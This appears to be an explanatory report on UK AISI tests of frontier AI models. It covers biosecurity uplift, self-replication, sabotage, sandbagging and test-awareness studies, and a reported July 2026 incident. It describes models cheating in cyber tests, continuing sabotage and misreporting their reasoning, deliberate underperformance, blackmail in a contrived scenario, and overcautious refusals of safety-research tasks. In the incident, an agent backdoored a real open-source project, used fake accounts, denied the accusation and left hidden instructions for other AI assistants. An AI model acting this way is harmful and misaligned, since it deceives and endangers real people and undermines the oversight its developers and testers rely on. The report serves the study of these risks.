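The research organisation Active Site, not AISI, ran the largest published trial in a physical laboratory, between June and August 2025. *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) describes the trial. Researchers randomly divided 153 people with little laboratory experience into two groups. The first group, of 77, had the internet and the latest models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, without the classifiers that normally block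 dangerous requests. The other 76 had only the internet. Both groups worked without human guidance, in four-hour sessions over eight weeks, on harmless tasks that resemble stages in building a virus from its genetic sequence.

Hong and colleagues had decided in advance to judge the trial by how many people completed all three core tasks. Four people with AI (5.2%) and five without it (6.6%) did so. The models often gave incorrect details for the hardest task, which required analysing genetic sequences. Both groups rated YouTube as more helpful than any single model. Between the second week and the eighth, the people with AI became less confident in it, while the people without it became more convinced that it would have helped them.

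This is the best evidence that expert-level test scores overstate the danger from novices, but it does not show that AI gave no help. So few people finished that two or three more successes in either group would have changed the result. Hong and colleagues had planned for completion rates of about 19% without AI and 40% with it. At the rate they actually saw without AI, the trial had only a 36% chance of detecting a doubling of the odds of finishing.

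The AI group did better on the measures with more data. In cell culture, the skill of keeping cells alive and growing, 69% of the AI group succeeded, compared with 55% of the internet group. That difference narrowly missed statistical significance. Among people who attended nearly every session, the difference was larger and significant, at 80% against 63%. The AI group also succeeded about six days earlier on average. Hong and colleagues divided the four main tasks into 22 steps, and the AI group had a higher completion rate on 21 of them.

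Active Site's *Does frontier AI enhance novices in molecular biology?* pooled the tasks in a statistical model. AI appeared to raise the success rate on a typical task by a factor of about 1.4. The plausible range ran from 0.74, which would mean that AI lowered the success rate, to 2.62. Active Site chose this analysis after seeing the results, so it deserves less weight than the main comparison. The paper sensibly concluded that a large effect was unlikely and a modest one was quite possible.

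AISI's own laboratory studies suggest that language models help novices more than the Active Site trial found. AISI reported in December 2025 that novices could succeed at hard laboratory tasks when they had a language model, and that those who used it more were more likely to succeed. It gave no figures and did not say how a comparison group did. Heavy users might have succeeded because they were more determined, not because of the model. In the Active Site trial, people who used the models more were not clearly more successful at cell culture. AISI said it hoped to release more of its results, but its blog had listed no such study by 26 October 2026. Until AISI releases them, the public Active Site trial is the stronger evidence, although AISI may know more than it has published.

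The trial was easier than a real attack in some ways and harder in others. Participants had a fully equipped laboratory and an inventory of materials, so they did not have to buy anything suspicious or hide what they were doing. They also did the tasks separately and did not have to combine them into one project. But they could not study at home or ask a friend, and they had only eight weeks, while a patient attacker might take a year. Some attackers would also have more training than a novice. Someone with a biology degree would be better at asking questions and spotting mistakes, so the tests against experts may be a better guide to how much a model would help them.

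These tests cannot show whether anyone intends to carry out an attack, which is for the police and intelligence agencies to find out. A model also cannot supply materials that its user has no way of obtaining, although it might suggest where to look. Even a clear laboratory result would therefore show only that one obstacle to an attack had become smaller.

Safeguards add another obstacle, but by December 2025 AISI had found ways past them in every system it had tested. The best-defended models had nonetheless become much harder to break.

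Laboratory trials are also slow. Hong and colleagues published their results in February 2026, nearly eight months after the trial began, and warned against using them to estimate the worst that frontier models could do. By then, developers had already replaced many of the models in the trial. AISI's written tests had shown signs of change from early 2024, long before anyone could say how much those signs mattered in practice. Ministers who wait for a conclusive trial may get results for models that nobody uses any more. They cannot rely on biosurveillance as a fallback either, because it looks for unusual outbreaks and can detect an attack only once the disease is present.

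### Rebuilding specialised biological tools

Biologists use specialised AI tools to design proteins or other molecules, or to predict how a change to a protein will affect it. Like language models, these tools could help an attacker. Righetti, Lukosiute and Black, in *Coding Agents Are Changing the Biosecurity Risk Landscape*, describe how biosecurity specialists used to separate the two dangers. They expected language models to "raise the floor" by helping novices, and biological tools to "raise the ceiling" by helping experts do things nobody could do before. Coding agents blur that division, because someone without the skill to build or modify a biological tool could ask an agent to do it.

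Some developers keep their tools' code private to protect their business or to control who uses a dangerous ability. On 26 October 2026 AISI announced a study of whether coding agents can get round this by rebuilding the tools. *ReproBAIT* (Muthupandiyan, Dur and colleagues, 2026), a joint project of AISI and the biosecurity group SecureBio, asked four agents to rebuild three tools. One, which the paper does not name, was a molecular design tool with private code. The others were ProteinMPNN, which chooses a sequence of amino acids to fit a given protein shape, and RFdiffusion3, which generates new protein structures.

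Each agent received either the abstract or the full text of the paper describing the tool. It also had training data, 12 hours and one graphics processor, but no internet access. The researchers then scored the new tool on one function of the original, where 100% meant that it matched the original's performance. For the two public tools, they also ran the original training code under the same time and computing limits.

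| Tool | Best agent's score with the full paper | Original code's score under the same limits | Average cost per attempt |
|---|---|---|---|
| Private molecular design tool | 101% | no public code | $13 |
| ProteinMPNN | 113% | 89% | $19 |
| RFdiffusion3 | 60% | 0% | $31 |

The highest scores all came from Anthropic's Claude Opus 5. For RFdiffusion3, the table leaves out GPT-5.6 Sol, which appeared to match the original but had compiled a list of known protein structures instead of training a model. The 60% score is also doubtful because nearly all the proteins in that attempt lacked beta sheets, a common structural element found in 98 of the original tool's 100 proteins. Muthupandiyan and colleagues did not count any attempt at RFdiffusion3 as a clear success. They could not tell whether the agents lacked the skill or needed more time, since the original code also failed within 12 hours.

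The agents scored above 100% by optimising for a single measure that the original developers had less reason to pursue, so these scores do not mean that they built better tools. For the private tool, the measure was the share of its output that consisted of chemically valid molecules, which is necessary but far from sufficient for a useful design tool. The agents may also have remembered some of the answers. ProteinMPNN has been public since 2022, and an automated check found signs of recalled details in 17 of the 24 attempts to rebuild it, compared with three of 24 for the private tool.

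This study makes restricting access look harder. A developer who publishes a paper but keeps the code private may still let others rebuild much of the tool. For ProteinMPNN, agents averaged 92% with the full paper and 85% with only the abstract, so publishing only the abstract would not have helped much. Muthupandiyan and colleagues had also wanted to test Claude Fable 5, but it refused the task. A closed model's refusal offers little protection if an open-weight model will do the work, and Kimi K3, one of the open-weight models tested, reached 98% on ProteinMPNN.

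However, the agents did not have to find or assemble the training data. If the data for a dangerous tool were private, an attacker would first have to collect or generate them, a step no agent in the study attempted. Controlling data may therefore be more effective than controlling code.

### Removing dangerous data from open models

AISI's second October study examined the effects of removing dangerous data before training, a common safeguard for open-weight models because users cannot switch it off as they can a filter. In *The Effectiveness and Durability of Pretraining Data Filtering in Protein Language Models*, Maiwald, McNeill and colleagues (2026) trained versions of ESM-2, a widely used model that learns from protein sequences much as a chatbot learns from text. They trained some versions on the full dataset and others on datasets without viral proteins. The models ranged from 8 million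 to 3 billion parameters.

Filtering made the models worse at predicting viral protein sequences but hardly changed their performance on other proteins. The larger filtered models were also worse at predicting the effects of mutations in viral proteins. Enlarging a model from 8 million to 3 billion parameters normally makes it much better at predicting these effects, but the filtered models got only 36% of that improvement for viral proteins, compared with 99% for other proteins.

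Further training on the missing data undid the protection and restored the lost performance. For the largest model, the computing time cost $47 to $79. The cost rose with model size, so it might become an obstacle for much larger models. The estimate excludes the work of finding suitable data, but most of the relevant protein data are already public. It also assumes someone who knows how to train a model, though a coding agent might now supply that skill.

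*Deep Ignorance* (2025), an earlier study with AISI co-authors, had seemed more encouraging. It tested language models whose developers had removed text on dangerous biology from the training data. These models withstood up to 10,000 steps of further training on about 300 million tokens, far more than safeguards added after training can withstand. But Maiwald and colleagues calculated that even this much retraining would cost less than $100 at current prices, if the attacker had a suitable dataset. Filtering protects open-weight models better than the alternatives do, but not well enough to rely on.

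Both studies measured scientific performance, and neither shows how much easier an attack would become. In the protein study, most of the effect came from one family of viruses, and filtering barely changed the mutation predictions for some others. The researchers also trained only one model of each kind, so chance may explain some of the differences between model sizes.

Maiwald and colleagues concluded that developers might also have to control access to the models or to the data behind them. Their results give some reason to think that data controls could be narrow, because the models needed examples from a particular viral family to do well on that family. Restricting data about a few dangerous families might therefore leave most research unaffected. This would work best for unpublished data, since nobody can take back what researchers have already downloaded.

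### The parts of self-replication

Tests for loss of control face a similar difficulty, because AISI cannot release a model onto the internet to see whether it spreads. A model self-replicates when it makes a working copy of itself on another computer. This matters because a developer can shut down a model on its own machines but may be unable to find or stop a copy elsewhere.

AISI built RepliBench, a set of 20 evaluations, to test the skills that a model would need to do this. They fall into four groups:

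- obtaining the model's weights, the parameters that a copy would need
- obtaining computing power, for instance by passing identity checks at a financial service and renting a server
- getting the copy to run on the new computer
- keeping it running there despite attempts to remove it

AISI tracked 11 of the evaluations over time. The best model from early 2023 succeeded less than 5% of the time, and by summer 2025 two frontier models succeeded more than 60% of the time. They were best at obtaining money and computing power, and had more trouble installing a copy and keeping it running.

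A model that averages 60% over separate tasks can have a much lower chance of completing them all, because that chance can't exceed its chance of completing the hardest one. In an invented example, a model has a 90% chance of succeeding at each of the first two tasks, 40% at the third and 20% at the fourth. Its average is 60%, but if the tasks are independent, its chance of completing all four is 0.9 × 0.9 × 0.4 × 0.2, or about 6.5%.

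As with attacks on simulated networks, repeated attempts would raise the chance of success, to about 74% over twenty independent tries, unless a failure alerted the cloud provider first. RepliBench's tasks are also simplified versions of the real ones, which a model would have to complete in sequence without anyone noticing. AISI judged in December 2025 that models were unlikely to manage this outside a controlled test.

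That judgement may be out of date. By 26 October 2026, about ten months later, AISI's blog listed no newer RepliBench results, although models had become much better at some of the relevant skills. A model that can take over a simulated company network, as several did in 2026, might be able to steal computing power instead of renting it and be better at staying on a machine. The first stage is trivial for an open-weight model. The published scores are therefore a poor guide to what the newest models could do.

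RepliBench tests whether a model could copy itself when asked to, not whether it would try to unprompted. As of December 2025, AISI had seen no evidence of a model trying to copy itself spontaneously.

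## Tests of model behaviour, and whether test results can be trusted

Researchers distinguish a model's capability, which is what it can do on request, from its propensity, which is what it tends to do unprompted or even against instructions. *Lessons from a Chimp* (Summerfield, Luettgau and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of shutdown. A model might try to stop researchers from shutting it down but not know how to reach the necessary commands. Another might be able to block a shutdown on request but never do so otherwise.

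Loss of control requires a model to have both a dangerous ability and a tendency to use it. A model that can copy itself but has no tendency to do so is dangerous mainly if a person tells it to. A model with the tendency but not the ability will fail, perhaps visibly, which would give its developer time to correct the problem before building a more capable model. Behavioural tests could therefore give the earliest warning of loss of control, but they are harder to interpret than capability tests. A single successful break-in is enough to show that a model can break in, but a model that behaves well in every test may still behave badly later.

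### Sabotage of safety research

AI companies use models to help with research on making later models safe. A model that secretly sabotaged this work could leave later models less safe without anyone noticing. AISI tested four Anthropic models for such sabotage and published the results in April 2026 in *Evaluating whether AI models would sabotage AI safety research*. The models were pre-release versions of Claude Mythos Preview and Claude Opus 4.7, plus Opus 4.6 and Sonnet 4.6.

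Each model acted as a research agent inside an AI company and had to complete whole tasks without human help. The 297 scenarios differed in the purpose of the research, the method, and whether the work threatened the model's continued operation. *UK AISI Alignment Evaluation Case-Study* (Souly, Kirk and colleagues, 2026) describes an earlier version of the tests. One kind of task was to produce training data that would make a model less inclined to preserve itself. A second AI model played the user and made up the software's responses, so the tested model's actions had no real effects.

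AISI found no case in which any of the four models started to sabotage its work unprompted. An automated grader flagged a few runs, but staff read them and concluded that the grader had made errors. Mythos Preview and Opus 4.7 almost never refused to help, whereas Sonnet 4.5 and a preview of Opus 4.5 had often refused in the earlier round. Sonnet 4.5 even declined to help AISI's researchers format descriptions of the scenarios, and its stated reason was that the research involved deception. The drop in refusals makes the newer result more informative, because a model that refuses a task has no chance to sabotage it.

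In a separate test, AISI gave each model a job that another model had already begun to sabotage, and checked whether the new model reported and corrected the problem or continued the sabotage. Mythos Preview actively continued it in 7% of cases, Sonnet 4.6 in 4%, Opus 4.6 in 3% and Opus 4.7 in none. For cases where the models could see the earlier model's reasoning about sabotage, AISI also compared what they told the user with their own reasoning. The two did not match in 65% of these cases for Mythos Preview, compared with 5% to 8% for Opus 4.6 and Sonnet 4.6, and AISI does not know why.

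Continuing sabotage is weaker evidence of danger than starting it, because a deployed model may never be given sabotage to continue. It is still relevant where several models share a project and one could take over another's work. AISI thinks models that continue sabotage may also be more likely to start it in situations the tests do not cover, but it has not established this.

AISI found no cases of a model starting sabotage in the 297 scenarios, but it could have missed rare ones. If AISI had run each scenario once, a model that sabotaged one task in a thousand at random would have had a 74% chance of sabotaging none of them. If a company gave the same model 10,000 research tasks, the model would sabotage about ten. The scenarios also covered only one kind of misbehaviour. Three months later, Mythos 5 took unsanctioned actions of a different kind in an AISI hacking test.

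### Models that recognise a test

More test runs would help only if models behave in tests as they do in real use. When AISI asked them to, all four models could reliably tell its test scenarios from real use.

*EvalDetectBench* (Li, Ochwang'i and colleagues, 2026) measured how well 12 models could tell tests from real use. The researchers collected 746 records of models at work, 413 from tests and 333 from real use, and asked each model up to five questions about each record, such as whether the conversation seemed to have arisen naturally. The models scored between 0.76 and 0.89, where 0.5 is guesswork and 1 is perfect. Claude Opus 4.6 scored 0.89, which means that, given a random test and a random piece of real use, it would rate the test as more test-like about 89% of the time. The newest models from Anthropic, OpenAI and Google each did better than older ones from the same company.

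This shows that models can spot a test when asked, but not that they consider whether they are being tested unprompted. Summerfield and colleagues had objected to an earlier study of this kind because sorting other conversations into tests and real use is different from understanding one's own situation.

Unprompted remarks about testing are more direct evidence, but they can also mislead. In the earlier sabotage tests, with reasoning switched on, Sonnet 4.5 mentioned that it might be in a test in 36.3% of cases, and the Opus 4.5 preview in 17.1%. Yet the Opus preview was slightly better at recognising some of the tests when AISI asked. Fewer such remarks therefore do not mean that a test has become more convincing.

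AISI has had some success in making its simulations more realistic. On ordinary programming tasks, the best model could distinguish the simulation from AISI staff's real work only 62% of the time, where guessing would give 50%. The sabotage scenarios remained easier to recognise because they were more sensitive than anything in the staff's everyday work, which is hard to avoid when testing for catastrophic behaviour. Souly and colleagues point out that the results would still be a fair guide if models were just as likely to mistake real high-stakes work for a test.

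An agent can also find out a lot from the computer system around it. In another April study, *What can sandboxed AI agents learn about their evaluation environments?*, AISI placed the open-source agent OpenClaw in a sandbox, an isolated environment for testing, and told it to learn what it could about why it was there. The agent identified AISI, worked out an employee's full name, and pieced together a timeline of some of the institute's research. AISI tightened the sandbox after each round, but the agent kept finding other ways to recover the same information. AISI had told the agent to investigate, so the study does not show that agents do this unprompted. Removing every clue may not work either, because an unusually empty environment is also a sign of a test.

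A model that recognises a test may behave well for that reason and look safer than it is, so officials get no warning. It may also behave badly because it recognises that nobody can get hurt, which could cause a false alarm. *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models* (2026) describes a case in which an outside evaluator declined to judge a frontier model's alignment (whether it reliably pursued the goals its developer intended) because the model mentioned testing too often for the results to be reliable.

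Researchers disagree about how much models change their behaviour when they recognise a test. According to *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (2026), Knecht and colleagues found that reasoning models behaved much the same whether or not they said they were being tested. But Li and colleagues cite several experiments in which models' safety-related behaviour changed after researchers altered the internal activity associated with recognising a test. Even a small average effect could be important, because a model might behave differently only in the rare situations that matter most.

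### Deliberate underperformance

A model that recognises a capability test could do badly on purpose, which researchers call sandbagging. Testers can reveal some abilities by giving a model a larger token budget, but an ability it hides deliberately might stay hidden however large the budget. The model would then look safer than it is, so its developer might release it with too few safeguards, and AISI's growth estimates could level off while the danger kept rising.

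*Auditing Games for Sandbagging* (Taylor, Black and colleagues, 2025) describes an exercise that AISI ran with Anthropic and the research organisation FAR.AI to find out whether testers could catch a model that deliberately underperforms. One team prepared five models. It trained two to underperform on certain tests unless the input contained a secret password, which let the researchers confirm that the models had the ability being tested. The other three were harmless, though some had odd habits that might arouse suspicion. A second team had to work out which models had been trained to underperform.

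The testers had 160 person-hours to question the models, study their answers and examine their internal activity. They classified one of the five correctly. They put the chance of underperformance above 90% for each of the three harmless models, but at only 25% for one that really was underperforming. In their report, the testers called this last model "the only model that should be deployed", according to Taylor and Bloom's summary of the exercise. After another 80 person-hours, with permission to train the models, they classified two of the five correctly, still below the average of 2.5 expected from coin tosses.

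AISI's *Auditing games for sandbagging detection* compares ten methods, including some that the researchers tried only after the exercise. The results depended largely on how much access each method required:

| Method | Access needed | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Reading the model's answers or questioning it | Ordinary use | Largely ineffective |
| Examining its internal activity | The model's internals | Promising, but easily confused |
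| Training it on correct answers from the same test | Ability to train the model | Restored full performance, but also improved some harmless models |
| Training it on a different test | Ability to train the model | Failed when the model underperformed only on selected tests |

Training on a single correct answer from the same test was enough to restore full performance. Testers could therefore remove underperformance without first knowing whether a model was underperforming. But correct answers are hard to provide for open-ended work such as research, and outside testers are often not allowed to train the model. AISI would still want to know whether a model had been hiding its abilities, because such a model might be deceptive in other ways.

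The exercise was artificial and used too few models to show how often testers would fail in practice. Its designers directly trained models to underperform, whereas a model that chose to underperform might have to reason about it in text that testers could read. In January 2026, Treutlein, Bowman and colleagues (2026) reported a more encouraging result from Anthropic. A person working with an automated auditing agent identified three models that Anthropic had trained to sabotage the company, and cleared two harmless ones. But Anthropic had not trained the saboteurs to hide what they were doing, so the result is weak evidence that auditors could catch models that do hide it.

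There is no good evidence that real models have deliberately underperformed in AISI's tests. *White Box Control at UK AISI* reports that the institute searched records of its past tests and found no overt signs of this, though some models had recognised that they were being tested. This is only modestly reassuring, because in the later exercise reading records was one of the least effective ways to detect deliberate underperformance.

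### Cheating

Cheating usually makes a model look more capable than it is. *Cheating behaviour in frontier model evaluations* (AISI, July 2026) defines cheating as taking a shortcut that the rules forbid or that lies outside the task's scope. In a hacking test, a model that searches the internet for the answer or attacks the testing system may score a point without showing the skill being tested.

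An automated monitor reviewed the models' actions in AISI's cyber tests and found that every model it checked had sometimes tried to cheat, although AISI had not prompted any of them to. The five models were all from OpenAI and Anthropic, and the rate for GPT-5.4 was 14.1%, according to The Decoder's *Every frontier AI model tested by Britain's safety institute tried to cheat*. The true rates may be higher, since the monitor may have missed some attempts. More capable models did not consistently cheat more, which suggests that training methods matter as well as ability.

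Asking the models whether they had cheated was not a reliable check. They did not always acknowledge what they had done, and described it as wrong less than half the time. Their written reasoning often did not mention the cheating either. In one run, AISI had accidentally set an impossible task. The model tried to get into AISI's testing infrastructure by running code on an outside service, which set off a security alert. The attempt did no damage, but AISI said it could have succeeded against a less secure system.

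A score inflated by cheating could cause a false alarm about a model's hacking ability. The cheating still matters after the score is corrected, because it shows that the model will break rules to reach a goal and so may be hard to control. AISI also tested this tendency in later simulations, where GPT-6 Astra carried out unsanctioned attacks more often than earlier OpenAI models did.

AISI staff read the records behind all of its published capability results. To the best of the institute's knowledge, no successful cheating has inflated those results. This makes the published hacking scores more credible, but checking takes time, which shortens the warning the tests can give. Checking also may not always be enough to make a result reliable. For example, cheating badly affected METR's evaluation of OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol.

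### Whether contrived scenarios exaggerate the danger

Some of the most alarming behaviour by models has occurred in scenarios that researchers designed to provoke it. In 2025 Anthropic gave models a fictional employee's emails, which revealed an affair and a plan to shut the model down. Some of the models resorted to blackmail. Summerfield and colleagues, all AISI researchers, objected that the scenario had put strong pressure on the model and removed other ways to reach its goal. The experiment showed that models could blackmail someone, but gave little evidence of how often they would do so in ordinary use.

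Summerfield and colleagues compared this AI research with attempts in the 1960s and 1970s to teach apes sign language. Researchers then had collected impressive anecdotes without checking how often similar signs would occur by chance, and had unknowingly prompted some of the signs they hoped to see. Studies of AI often lacked suitable comparisons too. A model given two conflicting instructions may follow the more sinister one simply because it was told to. Summerfield and colleagues suggested repeating such experiments with harmless conflicting instructions, for example about which dessert to recommend.

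In Transformer's *Are AI scheming evaluations broken?*, researchers defended the experiments. Aengus Lynch, who led the blackmail study, acknowledged that his team had deliberately closed off the harmless options. But he said that the model could still have accepted its replacement, and that a shocking demonstration helps people understand the risk. Sören Mindermann, another of the study's authors, said the criticisms applied to fewer papers than a quick reading would suggest. He agreed that the field needed more rigorous experiments, but thought it also needed quick, exploratory ones because models change so fast.

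In April 2026 AISI published a more systematic study, *How do environmental factors impact AI behaviour?*, which ran more than 600,000 tests on 23 models in 11 simulated settings. The tests randomly switched 12 features of the situation on and off. Six were strategic features, such as whether humans were monitoring the model, which should matter to a model pursuing its own goals. The other six included the date and whether the instructions told the model to avoid actions that humans would disapprove of.

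The strategic features accounted for about half of the changes in behaviour. Giving the model a goal of its own, or suggesting that the humans had a different goal, each multiplied the rate of unsanctioned behaviour by roughly 1.5. Instructions also had large effects, so some of the misbehaviour may come from ambiguity. Both sides were therefore partly right, since wording alone does not explain bad behaviour in contrived scenarios, but that behaviour cannot be used to estimate how often models misbehave in real use. The share attributed to strategic features also depends on which 12 features AISI chose.

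If people read the result of a contrived scenario as a prediction of everyday behaviour, the model will look more dangerous than it is. Repeated false alarms could make officials slower to act on a real danger. After the 2025 critique appeared, David Sacks, Donald Trump's AI czar, called the methods behind such tests flawed and said they were designed to grab headlines. But ignoring extreme scenarios would also be risky, because the situations in which control matters most are unusual almost by definition.

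### Whether oversight will become harder

In May 2026 AISI published *Loss of Oversight*, in which Taylor, Heitmann and colleagues studied whether people will still be able to find such problems in future models. The researchers interviewed 25 experts from AI companies, government, universities and non-profits, and reviewed existing research. They concluded that today's methods mostly work but depend on features of current models that are likely to disappear unless developers act. They identified more than twenty ways in which oversight could get worse.

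The most important of these features is the chain of thought, the readable text in which a model works through a problem. It sometimes reveals that a model is cheating or suspects it is being tested, though much of the cheating in AISI's hacking runs did not show up there. Future models might reason inside their internal calculations instead, leaving nothing to read. Training that rewards a model for reasoning that looks acceptable can also make the chain of thought less useful, because the model may learn to leave out the incriminating parts. Taylor and Heitmann's team therefore recommended that developers keep some sources of evidence out of training, so that those sources can still be used as independent checks.

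The experts disagreed about how likely models were to stop reasoning in text, and about whether a model's behaviour in contrived scenarios is useful evidence of its intentions. They also disagreed about whether watching a model's actions, without access to its reasoning, would be enough to prevent harm. Taylor's personal view is that people can usually catch today's models deliberately doing something bad, but that oversight may be much easier now than it will be later.

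If oversight gets worse, models will tend to look safer than they are, because their remaining problems will be harder to see. AISI warned in *Will it become harder to oversee AI systems?* that some of this decline could go unnoticed, since developers do not routinely track many of the features oversight depends on. Worse oversight would also weaken the monitoring that catches problems tests miss. Anthropic discovered Mythos Preview's most concerning behaviour only when it monitored the model's use inside the company, according to the Institute for Security and Technology's *What Anthropic’s Mythos Preview Tells Us About AI Loss of Control Risk*.

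## The July 2026 incident in the AI Security Institute's own tests

Between 25 and 28 July 2026, AI agents that AISI was testing acted over the internet against real people and organisations. Models had often cheated in AISI's hacking tests, but the institute had never seen one try to deceive members of the public.

The evaluation was routine and meant to compare a new cyber range with an existing one. According to AISI's *Incident Report*, the institute ran seven models on the two ranges, 122 times in total. Each agent had to solve a security challenge, such as retrieving a protected piece of data from the simulated network.

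AISI deliberately made the conditions permissive to measure the most that the models could do. It gave the agents open access to the internet so that they could download tools and work as a capable human attacker would. It also switched off the developers' cyber classifiers, the filters that normally block hacking. Other testers commonly used the same arrangement.

### What the agents did

AISI counted 19 unsanctioned actions (those outside the scope of the test) in 10 of the 122 runs. Anthropic's Mythos 5 took 17, and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol took the other two, both in a single run.

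Most of the 19 came from one Mythos 5 agent, which spent 34 hours on a supply-chain attack, according to The Hacker News' *Claude Mythos 5 Tried to Backdoor a Real Open-Source Project in Testing* (2026). In such an attack, the attacker tampers with software that the real target is likely to install. The agent had searched the internet for anything connected with the exercise and found an open-source project whose name happened to match one of its keywords. Another coincidence led it to a second developer, and neither had any connection to AISI. The agent planned to hide malicious code in the software and wait for an automatic update to install it on a machine inside the simulated network. The plan rested on false assumptions, but the code could have infected anyone who later downloaded the software.

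The agent researched the people who maintain the project's code, created fake identities, and submitted the malicious code together with a genuine bug fix. SC Media's *Student thwarted real-world supply chain attack by rogue Mythos 5 agent* reported that Sinan Can Demir, a student at the University of Texas at Dallas, warned the maintainer about the malicious code. The agent denied the accusation, edited its submission to look harmless, and used a second fake account to vouch for the code. It also sent messages and files directly to real people, and left hidden instructions meant to trick other developers' AI coding assistants.

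The maintainer refused the change. AISI found no evidence of real-world harm, but said that the margin between failure and success had been narrow in several cases and had depended on people being vigilant.

Some agents also helped each other. iTnews' *Anthropic's Mythos 5 targeted real developers in UK cyber test* reports that one Mythos 5 agent published the login details of its GitHub account so that other agents working on the same challenge could use it. Later agents found and used what earlier ones had left. GPT-5.6 Sol, in its one run, opened accounts with six internet services to put its attack tools online, but the attack failed for a technical reason.

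Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) noted that Mythos 5 took unsanctioned actions in nine of its 43 runs. GPT-5.6 Sol took them in one of its 35 runs, and the other five models took none in their 44. Treating these figures as rates of 21%, 3% and zero would be a mistake because agents reused each other's accounts, so the runs were not independent. The Hacker News also pointed out that AISI had not shown that it tested Mythos 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol under matching conditions.

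### How AISI found out

On the morning of 28 July, AISI's security monitoring flagged data leaving a test system through Tor, a network that disguises where internet traffic comes from. The team running the evaluation began reviewing the agent's activity within minutes and soon found the malicious code. AISI declared a security incident, and within about an hour of the alert it had stopped all related evaluations and isolated the machines. It then worked with GitHub, which hosts the project, to remove what the agents had left behind, and published its account on 4 August.

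AISI responded quickly once it knew, but the unsanctioned behaviour had started about three days before the alert. Demir's warning also came before AISI stopped the agent, which had time to deny it, rewrite the code and post from another account. If the maintainer had accepted the first version, people might have installed it before anyone at AISI noticed.

The alert came from general network monitoring because AISI had nothing designed to watch the evaluation as it ran. Such monitoring can spot unusual traffic, but an agent attacking a GitHub project may look much like one downloading a tool from GitHub. Risky Bulletin's *Meta's AI joins Anthropic and OpenAI in the hacky-hacky* explained that the Tor traffic stood out because the agents already had legitimate internet access. The agent had used Tor to get round some of GitHub's restrictions. If it had managed to do so over an ordinary connection,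 the alert might never have come.

AISI blamed the incident on its decision to allow open internet access, which it had judged an acceptable risk for earlier generations of models and did not reconsider quickly enough as the models improved. All its other evaluations already had fine-grained network controls. AISI also had recent reasons to reconsider. On 21 July, four days before the behaviour began, it published its findings on cheating, and OpenAI made a security disclosure that AISI later compared with its own incident.

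AISI's job is to tell others when models have become too capable for the precautions around them, and it was slow to act on the same problem in its own tests. In its defence, four days is very little time to redesign a test, and the staff who studied cheating may not have been the ones who set up the ranges.

### Whether the set-up caused the behaviour

AISI's basic explanation was that the agent kept looking for a way to complete a hard task and tried routes that nobody had intended. AISI had also made the task harder in a number of runs by misconfiguring the instructions, so that the agent wrongly believed there was no solution within the rules. But the misconfiguration can't be the whole explanation, because the agent behaved the same way in some runs where it had what it needed to solve the task properly.

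AISI had not told the agents to avoid deceiving people or to limit what they did online. It said such instructions had not previously seemed necessary for models with alignment training, which is supposed to teach a model to respect these limits without a reminder.

Critics could reasonably say that AISI created the conditions for an attack and then reported one. Constellation Research's *UK's AISI finds 19 instances where Anthropic's Mythos, OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol tried* argued that models do not necessarily go rogue on their own but are easy enough to set up to attack. Anthropic and OpenAI also said the conditions did not reflect normal use of their models, according to Meta.mk's *Нов инцидент на системите за вештачка интелигенција*.

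AISI accepted that its choices had enabled the behaviour to some degree, but said that nobody had instructed the agent to deceive anyone and that the behaviour was "possible, sustained, and new" however unusual the conditions. It also stressed that the tested configurations were not commercially available. This is a weaker point for Mythos 5 than for most models, because Anthropic offers it only to invited organisations, for defensive security work, and iTnews reported that they receive it without the classifiers built into the public model, Fable 5.

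The hardest question was whether the agent knew that its targets were real, and in August the evidence was mixed. In one passage of its reasoning, the agent judged that GitHub was probably real, but it seems to have treated the two developers as characters in the exercise. Clearer information should have stopped the agent if it was mistaken, but might make little difference if it was looking for a reason to carry on.

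### Replaying the attack

AISI published an experiment on this question on 23 October, in *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour* (Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues, 2026). The experiment started from the point just before the agent submitted its malicious code. On long tasks, an agent periodically condenses its work so far into a summary and continues from that. The researchers edited the summary, removing misleading words such as "persona" and adding up to 16 pieces of information suggesting or stating that the maintainer was a real person with no connection to the test. They then either let Mythos 5 continue, in a simulation with no internet access, or asked it about the situation.

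With about four of these additions, Mythos 5 began to usually answer that the attack would be harmful and out of scope, but its behaviour did not change. With all 16, it continued the attack, or prepared to, in each of 25 runs. The researchers then added a section headed "DO NOT ATTACK", and Mythos 5 still continued in three of 25 runs.

The facts about the maintainer therefore changed Mythos 5's statements but not its actions, while a direct prohibition stopped it most of the time. This suggests that the missing instructions mattered a good deal in July, and that instructions alone are not a safe form of containment. A ban might work better in the original task, where operators would normally put it, than in a summary.

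Mythos 5 also gave bad reasons for thinking the maintainer was fictional. The most common was that the project contained a file of instructions for an AI coding assistant, which many human developers use. In some answers it cited the date, 2026, as a sign that the world was made up, although Anthropic had deployed the model in June 2026. Järviniemi and colleagues identified 15 types of clearly invalid justification. All of them supported the conclusion that the maintainer was simulated and so could be attacked, whereas honest confusion would probably have produced some errors in the other direction.

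The researchers call this "motivated reasoning". They suspect training favoured models whose conclusions help them finish the task, whether or not the evidence supports those conclusions. They could not test this without details of how Anthropic trained the model. They also relied heavily on the model's own written reasoning and answers, which may not reflect what drives its behaviour.

Anthropic's separate analysis is the best evidence against the claim that the set-up was to blame. Kumari's *Anthropic's Mythos 5 ignored risks, targeted real GitHub project in test* reports that when Anthropic replayed the run from a particular point, Mythos 5 started the attack in 83% of attempts, while three other models did so in 0% to 13%. Since the models behaved very differently in the same situation, the model mattered as well as the set-up.

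Like Mythos 5, five other models from Anthropic and OpenAI often continued the attack in AISI's replays in situations where, when asked, they said it would harm real people. Only Opus 5.5 never did. The gap between what the models said and what they did depended partly on the question. When the researchers asked only whether the maintainer was real, the gap was clear only in Mythos 5, Opus 4.8 and Opus 5.

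### Simulated attacks by GPT-6 Astra and other models

AISI also built 100 simulated hacking challenges to test whether models would do this in other situations. In each one, earlier attempts had failed and the internet appeared to be available by accident. A second AI model simulated the surroundings, as in AISI's sabotage tests.

AISI published the results for GPT-6 Astra on 28 September. Souly, Fronsdal and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating Whether GPT-6 Astra Performs Unsanctioned Supply-Chain Attacks*, found that it tried to deliver malicious code to an outside project in 29% of runs, compared with 6% for GPT-5.6 Sol and none for GPT-5.5. The October investigation used similar scenarios to compare eight models, with slightly different figures for the OpenAI ones:

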